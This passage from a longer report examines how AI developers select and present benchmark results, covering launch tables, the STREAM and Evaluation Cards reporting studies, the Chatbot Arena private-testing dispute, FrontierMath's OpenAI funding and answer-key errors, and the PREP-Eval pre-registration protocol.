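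## How developers select results: launch tables and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

An index maker gives every model the same list of benchmarks, but a developer can choose a new list each time it announces a model. Launch announcements usually include a table of benchmark scores, often with scores for rival models, and the developer has probably run many more tests than the table shows. Even if every score is accurate, readers can't tell whether the developer picked the benchmarks because they matter or because the model did well on them.

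### What developers put in their launch tables

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies. The researchers read press releases and company blog posts but excluded the longer technical reports. They recorded by hand every benchmark the announcements mentioned and found 231. Twenty-seven of the releases mentioned none.

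They then classified each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, using 22 categories such as mathematics and coding. One researcher assigned the categories and the others reviewed them. The categories let them compare a benchmark's stated purpose with the developer's description of the benchmark.

Developers had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 47% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. A customer comparing two launches might therefore find very few scores in common. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the sample includes models that generate images, sound or video, and mathematics tests don't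 suit an image generator.

The labels developers give benchmarks are harder to excuse. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but developers presented it as a coding benchmark only 54% of the time. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, which is defensible, since programming takes reasoning. xAI first put it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", which sounds more like marketing than the name of an ability. Similarly, developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, to show how much a model knows or how well it reasons. But its questions cover only chemistry, physics and biology, and it was designed to help researchers find ways of checking answers that even experts struggle to verify.

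Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in launch announcements currently work as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress. The evidence for flexibility is good, but the evidence about motives is weaker because the researchers saw only what developers published and couldn't count the unfavourable results that developers withheld. Proving selective reporting would require either a developer's internal results or a list, made in advance, of the benchmarks it planned to report.

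Criticism of a benchmark seems to have had little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that report. There might have been more without it, so the criticism may have had some effect, but developers evidently felt free to keep using the test. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified in 2026 shows that a developer can respond to a benchmark's faults, but OpenAI did so voluntarily. Customers and journalists can ask why a benchmark was dropped from a launch table, but the developer doesn't have to answer unless a customer is big enough to insist.

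### Why developers choose their own tests

Developers increasingly use benchmarks they built themselves. In the 2025 announcements, Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. More than half were new that year. OpenAI featured ten of its own.

There are good reasons for this. One is saturation, when the best models score so highly on a test that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* describes public benchmarks for biological risk as common but quick to saturate. Another is that models acquire abilities for which no test exists. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' sample dated from 2025, when developers were starting to sell models as agents that carry out long tasks.

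Developers can also see what customers ask for and where the model fails, which an academic who builds a benchmark usually can't. Sometimes a developer alters an existing test because it finds it too easy or artificial. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic", as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

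These are good reasons to add a test, but they don't justify hiding the results of the old ones, which take up one line each in a table. A developer could repeat the benchmarks from its previous launch, add the new ones, and explain any removals. It should also say who made each benchmark and who paid for it, since a sponsor may have had access to the questions, as happened with FrontierMath.

### What is missing from the published record

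Even when a developer publishes a score, outsiders often can't reproduce it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, developers and other evaluators into one format. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The tool checks whether each record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary between attempts. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records for these pairs contained 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained practically none.

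Reuel and colleagues also checked how well each benchmark was documented, using 28 items that include its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. That figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is, because the tool takes most of its descriptions from a separate collection and had found a matching entry for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A setting that a developer mentions only in a footnote may also be missing from the database, although a footnote helps readers only a little if they have to search for it.

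Few people check anyone else's scores. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found 181 measurements that more than one organisation had reported, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Differences in the harness, rather than mistakes, could explain many of these disagreements, but nobody can tell without the settings.

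### STREAM: what a safety report should disclose

Developers also publish safety test results in longer documents called model reports or system cards. These documents matter more than launch tables for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological dangers, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

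STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability or its absence, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, whether graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | The version tested, active safeguards, prompts and tools used to get the model's best performance |
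| Model performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what results would have changed it, how long staff had to consider them |

For each criterion, the grader awards one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. For example, a developer meets the minimum for test size by stating how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit requires the size of the original and an explanation of how the developer chose the questions. The grader scores each test separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which can cover the whole report. For full credit on one criterion, the developer must also say whether it registered in advance what results would change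 its conclusion.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out details that could help an attacker without losing credit if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government safety institute, and publishes that organisation's statement about them. This is a sensible compromise, though the public then has to trust the organisation. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would keep more from the public. It reserves in-depth descriptions of methods for trusted networks, whereas STREAM requires developers to publish them unless they are sensitive.

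McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every STREAM criterion. But STREAM scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe its faults in full and get a perfect score.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. At least one report met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and eight of those in full, but none met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed its conclusion. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report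 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's five of 19.

Leaving out a detail about a test can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came after OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

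Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it still gives readers a much better idea of the possible danger than a comparison with earlier models does.

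All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score some criteria differently. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalizing the scores. They also picked companies that already disclosed more than most, so the results probably make the industry of early 2025 look better than it was.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, makes the more serious complaint that developers often publish strong results on dangerous tasks and then call the model safe without explaining why. Epoch AI agrees that existing tests reveal only a limited amount, but thinks this uncertainty largely justified Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter precautions. STREAM would help readers judge such decisions, but it is voluntary, and the only penalty for a low score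 is embarrassment.

### Chatbot Arena and its votes

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by someone other than the model developers, but developers may still be able to select their results. Anyone can type a prompt on the site, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site opened in 2023, and by May 2025 its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

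The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

LMArena converts the strengths to an Elo-like scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the other model, and a 15-point lead means about 52%. The method can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that the votes behind a score are a fair sample of the model's performance, and that the kinds of prompts stay much the same over time. LMArena therefore affects the ranking when it decides which models to show, when to retire them and which scores to publish.

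*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyses data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and argues that LMArena's policies favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result and unusual access to evidence. They had asked LMArena in November 2024 why users saw Cohere's model less often than rival models. The next month LMArena published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the researchers kept noticing differences and began a full study.

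The researchers' main complaint was that developers could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and release only the one they liked best. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

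Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, added the downloadable version and promised to revise its rules. Here the leaderboard's operator acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could publicly question a developer and damage its reputation.

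### Unequal data and disappearing models

Singh and colleagues also found that the biggest developers received far more data from users. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could take part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

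This matters because developers can learn from the prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data from Chatbot Arena, and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from the site. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
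|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The extra data more than doubled the win rate but slightly lowered the MMLU score, so the model had improved on the kind of prompts Arena users write but not in general knowledge.

LMArena officially listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 without telling their developers. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88 or 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference. Retirement can distort scores because the mix of prompts changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A model that is good at Russian doesn't benefit from this change if it has already been retired. In a simulation with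 four models, where the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

### How much does the best of ten gain?

Private testing can raise a developer's score even if none of its variants is better than the others. Every Arena score has some random error, because a different group of voters would give a slightly different result. If a developer enters ten equally good variants and keeps the highest score, it is selecting the score with the most favorable random error.

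Suppose the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, and let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one error is below *x* standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of an error. The probability that all ten are below *x* is then Φ(*x*)¹⁰. This equals one half at *x* = 1.50, where Φ(*x*) is 0.933, so the largest of the ten errors is above 1.50 standard errors half the time. Its average is slightly higher, at 1.54. If the standard error is 10 points, the winning variant will score about 15 points above its true level.

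| Equally good variants tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The gain grows slowly after the first few variants. Fifteen points is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap was therefore not unusual, but it shows that chance alone can move a model past four competitors.

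They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. When variants truly differ, the top score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose a developer's ten variants differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is also 10. The scores will then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best will be about 22 points above the average. Half of that lead will be real and half luck. Private testing can thus help a developer find a better model while also exaggerating how good it is.

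### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted some of the paper's recommendations but disputed most of its main claims.

LMArena objected most strongly to the estimated size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. It was right, because by the calculation above, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while gaining 50 from 20 requires only 27. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits a standard error of about 5. The effect is therefore probably much smaller than the simulation suggested,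 but LMArena's estimate confirms that it exists.

LMArena added that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This is also true, but the speed depends on how the votes from private testing are counted. If a model has 2,000 of these votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, and all count equally, a 15-point advantage falls to about 7.5. Discarding the votes from private testing would remove the advantage at once.

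LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. The researchers had argued that a developer can pick whichever score came out higher by chance, even when the copies are equal in quality, and overlapping margins don't prevent that.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that large developers entered more because they built more. It told The Decoder that it tried to satisfy every request within that capacity. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also denied that private testing was an unstated policy, because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Yet it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state"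 that everyone could test several variants. A developer reading the old rules could easily have missed this, and the opportunity wasn't equal if only some competitors knew about it.

The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the contests, partly because they used terms differently. LMArena said the share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% that it attributed to the researchers. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often and said this gave users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website that needs visitors, but a statistician would more often show the models whose scores were most uncertain.

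LMArena's stronger point was that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of live human votes. The researchers had already reported a 98.6% correlation between results on those prompts and the live ranking. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts, so the experiment shows that Arena data can help, but not how much it would help on the leaderboard.

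Willison thought LMArena's first public answers had missed the most interesting issue, which was that a developer can use private scores to choose which model to release, and the public never learns how the others did. LMArena had said that it published a score only for the model a developer released.

### What the criticism changed

LMArena's policy of 27 May 2025 adopted some of the researchers' five recommendations.

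| Recommendation | LMArena's policy of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant permanently | Not adopted: scores of unreleased models go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, but a "provisional" label if a developer tested more than ten in parallel |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted: the same rules on age, price and quality apply to all |
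| Show models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly: new models appear more often, but so do the top ten |
| List every retired model | Adopted from 15 June 2025 |

The provisional label remains until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests exactly ten variants avoids the label, although picking the best of ten can inflate the score by about 1.5 standard errors. LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. They still couldn't detect this kind of selection from the public ranking alone, because it doesn't show how much of a high score is due to luck.

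Criticism of the leaderboard had more effect than criticism of launch tables, probably because Cohere could question LMArena as a participant and produce its own data. The volunteers whose votes the leaderboard depends on had less influence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with its central claim about private testing intact.

In 2026, Baack and colleagues still used the leaderboard to help choose which developers to study. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. Fairer rules for private testing would make the ranking a better measure of what voters like, but they would not answer this objection, because voters could still favor persuasive answers. Printing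 the number of private variants beside each score would be a simple improvement that would help readers estimate how much of a model's lead might be luck.

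## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a company it tests

Developers could test models privately on Chatbot Arena, but none of them owned the leaderboard. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but OpenAI paid for it, owned the problems and could see most of the answers. The public learned about the ownership and access only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the benchmark.

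### The benchmark and the record

Epoch AI released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 because leading models had nearly saturated older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it. The core set of 300 had three tiers. Tier 1 problems were about as hard as a difficult undergraduate or olympiad question, and Tier 3 problems resembled the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, thought the hardest might remain beyond AI for several years, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch.

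On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hours earlier Epoch AI had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The first four versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new line didn't reveal that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them. Those facts came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong.

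Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any developer's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November launch and got an answer in time for the o3 announcement, so OpenAI in effect decided when the public would learn who had paid.

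### What the contributors had been told

Epoch AI told the mathematicians not to email about the problems or put them into common online tools for writing mathematics and running code, and they signed non-disclosure agreements. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that these agreements covered only the problems, and that most contributors reportedly believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access.

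Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the LessWrong post: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians, but not systematically, that an unnamed AI company was paying. He also said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company sponsored the work. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it didn't tell many of them that an AI company was paying.

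Some readers of the post saw no harm, since OpenAI has plenty of other hard problems to train on. Others replied that good tests are much scarcer than training material. A developer that holds the problems can score many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, while one that has to ask Epoch AI for each test learns only how its finished model did. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous progress, and would not have wanted to speed it up. These contributors had lost the chance to refuse, even if OpenAI gained nothing from the problems.

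Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsors publicly and to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they began work. Its FrontierMath pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The promise was voluntary, but a later standard, AEF-1, contains rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest.

### A verbal promise and a held-out set

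Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Readers urged him to get the promise in writing, which would at least have made a breach legally riskier. One contributor doubted this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise and developers sometimes train on data without noticing.

A ban on training also doesn't stop a team from using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. The short time between the benchmark's creation and the o3 announcement makes his account plausible, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

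Testing with a held-out set, meaning problems that developers don't receive, requires less trust. Besiroglu wrote as though Epoch AI already had such a set, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing one. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. So when o3's score made the news, nobody outside OpenAI had verified it, and the held-out set meant for that purpose was unfinished.

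Epoch AI withheld more of its next problems from OpenAI. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that two are public, that OpenAI received 28 of the other 48 with their solutions, and that Epoch AI kept back the remaining 20 entirely. The held-out share rose from a sixth to about two fifths, and OpenAI no longer received the statements of the held-out problems.

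This arrangement made it possible to look for signs of an unfair advantage. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once. Five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received, and three were among the 28 that it had. If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it should have solved a larger share of the 28. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage. If the two groups were equally hard and access made no difference, five or more of the eight would be among the 20 withheld problems about 18% of the time.

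### Why the two organisations' scores differed

When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap was similar for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's report and 11% in Epoch AI's. That difference exasperated a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post.

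These gaps are weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the harness can change a score a great deal. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's own figures for o3-mini, which scored 32% with a tool for running Python code and 20% without it, even though it had eight tries at each problem when it lacked the tool. The released o3 also differed from the model that OpenAI had tested in December. Comparing held-out problems with shared ones under a single harness, as the Tier 4 results allow, is a much better way to look for contamination.

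### Errors in the answer key

Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find, since few people could read the problems. OpenAI, which could read them, found more errors than it had expected while testing its models, according to henry. Epoch AI then began its own review, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked each one. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid.

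Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, a final count higher than the earlier one.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI's capabilities index already allows for the errors in the easier tiers. By the same reasoning, if all 19 errors in Tier 4 had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the first version. In October 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. They had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists both figures. Wrong official answers probably explain some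 of the problems that the models seemed unable to solve.

On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5%, or about 8% when adjusted for a ceiling of 62%, so nearly all the rise came from better models. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

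OpenAI's access can't explain this result. The revised tier has 41 private problems, and a score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of them. Unless its access has grown since 2025, OpenAI had the solutions to at most 28, so Astra solved at least 12 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never received.

### Owning, choosing and certifying

The January 2025 dispute mixed up three questions: who owns the problems, who chooses the criterion, and who certifies the answers. An evaluator can handle one of these well and another badly.

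OpenAI's ownership gave it an advantage over its rivals, because only OpenAI could practise on the problems or study its models' mistakes on them. The commenter on the *Don't over-update* post pointed out that OpenAI's exclusive deal presumably also stopped Epoch AI from showing people what the models could reliably do by publishing problems once every leading model could solve them. But OpenAI's ownership didn't cause the errors in the answers, and its access helped to expose them.

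Epoch AI chose the criterion, which was whether a model can solve problems whose final answers a computer can check. The model writes a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. It may run code and use up to a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Checking only the final answer makes marking quick and consistent, but it excludes mathematics that doesn't end in such an answer and gives no credit for reasoning.

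When Tier 4 opened, models had taken advantage of this to solve three of its problems between them, each time relying on a true assumption that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The *Don't over-update* post noted that o3-mini, despite its success on FrontierMath, apparently couldn't solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. Epoch AI might well have chosen the same criterion, with the same weakness, if its sponsor had not been OpenAI.

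Epoch AI has since tried other criteria. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra scored 98% on another test of research-level mathematics in the same month.

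The lower figure is a success rate for only one list and one budget, and AI systems had already settled several other open problems by then. Adamczewski and Bloom chose a fixed list because Tao had complained that developers announce successes but not failures. If we don't know how many problems a developer tried, we can't tell from a handful of solutions how often its model succeeds.

An editorial board of mathematicians helped choose the questions for another set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Bloom, who sat on the board, admits in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that every mathematician will wonder why some of the problems are there, because tastes differ widely. Epoch AI also published a rule for problems that turn out to have no solution. If the proof that no solution exists is mainly AI's work, the problem counts as solved by AI, and if it is mainly human work, Epoch AI removes it. The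 rule is useful, but someone still has to judge whether the proof was mainly AI or human work.

Certifying answers is another separate job. For Tiers 1 to 4, the mathematician who wrote each problem supplied the official answer, and the 2026 review showed how often that wasn't enough. Lean removes most of the doubt about a proof, but a person must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Burnham (2026) warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that some of the formal statements may contain errors. If one does, a model could give a valid proof that doesn't answer the original question.

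Human referees can notice such a mismatch, and can also judge qualities that Lean ignores. In First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, referees grade complete AI proofs of results that mathematicians had proved but not yet published. Lauren Williams, one of its organisers, told Harvard FAS that a few of the AI solutions were correct and very different from the human proofs, while others were correct but strange or clunky. The referees sometimes withheld full approval because citations were inadequate. Refereeing gives a fuller picture of a model's mathematics than a single number does, but it takes experts' time, and their grades can differ.

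### How other benchmarks compare

FrontierMath received more scrutiny than most benchmarks, but many others also have faults. In *BetterBench* (2024), Anka Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, covering each stage from design to maintenance. They found that quality varied widely. Most benchmarks did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

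*Measuring what Matters*, the review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, was much broader. Its 29 expert reviewers examined how 445 articles defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and supported their conclusions. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most defined the ability they set out to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions.

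Epoch AI does better than most on statistics. When GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem on Tier 4, Epoch AI pointed out that the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a test of 48 problems, each is worth about two percentage points. But someone had to work through the problems to find FrontierMath's wrong answers, because reading the documentation would not have revealed them.

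Humanity's Last Exam shows how wrong answers can accumulate in a benchmark. CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, collected difficult academic questions and kept those that leading models failed. Even a model that reasons well will usually be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong, so this kind of filter keeps faulty questions while removing sound ones.

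Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain, and more than half of the finished test is faulty. The error rate keeps rising as models improve, unless experts recheck the remaining questions.

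The errors FutureHouse reported in the exam's chemistry and biology answers fit this explanation. Reviewers later checked all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged and 1,143 after revision. They could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong.

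Epoch AI has since launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits AI benchmarks and publishes information about their quality, as Stewart (2026) reported in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI has learned from experience what can go wrong, but its own benchmarks need an outside auditor who has access to the private problems and takes no money from OpenAI.

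## PREP-Eval and other attempts to fix choices in advance

An auditor can find wrong answers in a finished benchmark, but can't easily discover which other benchmarks, settings or thresholds an evaluator tried and dropped. Pre-registration is meant to solve that problem by putting the plan on record before the results are known. Medical researchers and psychologists have pre-registered studies for years, and AI evaluators now have a detailed protocol of their own, PREP-Eval. Its ten authors work at universities, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the European Commission's AI Office, though the two from the Commission wrote in a personal capacity.

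### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, divide an evaluation into six phases, a layout they adapted from a 1990s guide to data-mining projects.

In phase 1, the evaluator writes down why it is running the test, who will rely on the results and what would count as success, then turns these goals into technical objectives. Carro and colleagues separate the goals from the objectives because many evaluators start with what to measure and never state the purpose. The evaluator also lists its resources and constraints, and asks whether its expectations about the outcome might bias the design.

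In Phase 2, the design phase, the evaluator surveys the available methods, picks one and justifies the choice. Popularity alone isn't an acceptable reason, although Carro and colleagues found that it is the main reason developers give for the benchmarks in their system cards. The evaluator also specifies the analysis, including the metrics and how to measure uncertainty.

In phase 3 the evaluator turns the work from the first two phases into a project plan and, at step 3.2, registers both in a repository that records the date. The registration leaves out sensitive or irrelevant details, such as the names of team members. The evaluator can publish the plan, share it only with a review board or another trusted outside body, or keep it private for the time being. If the plan is kept private, nobody outside the organisation can check it until the evaluator releases it.

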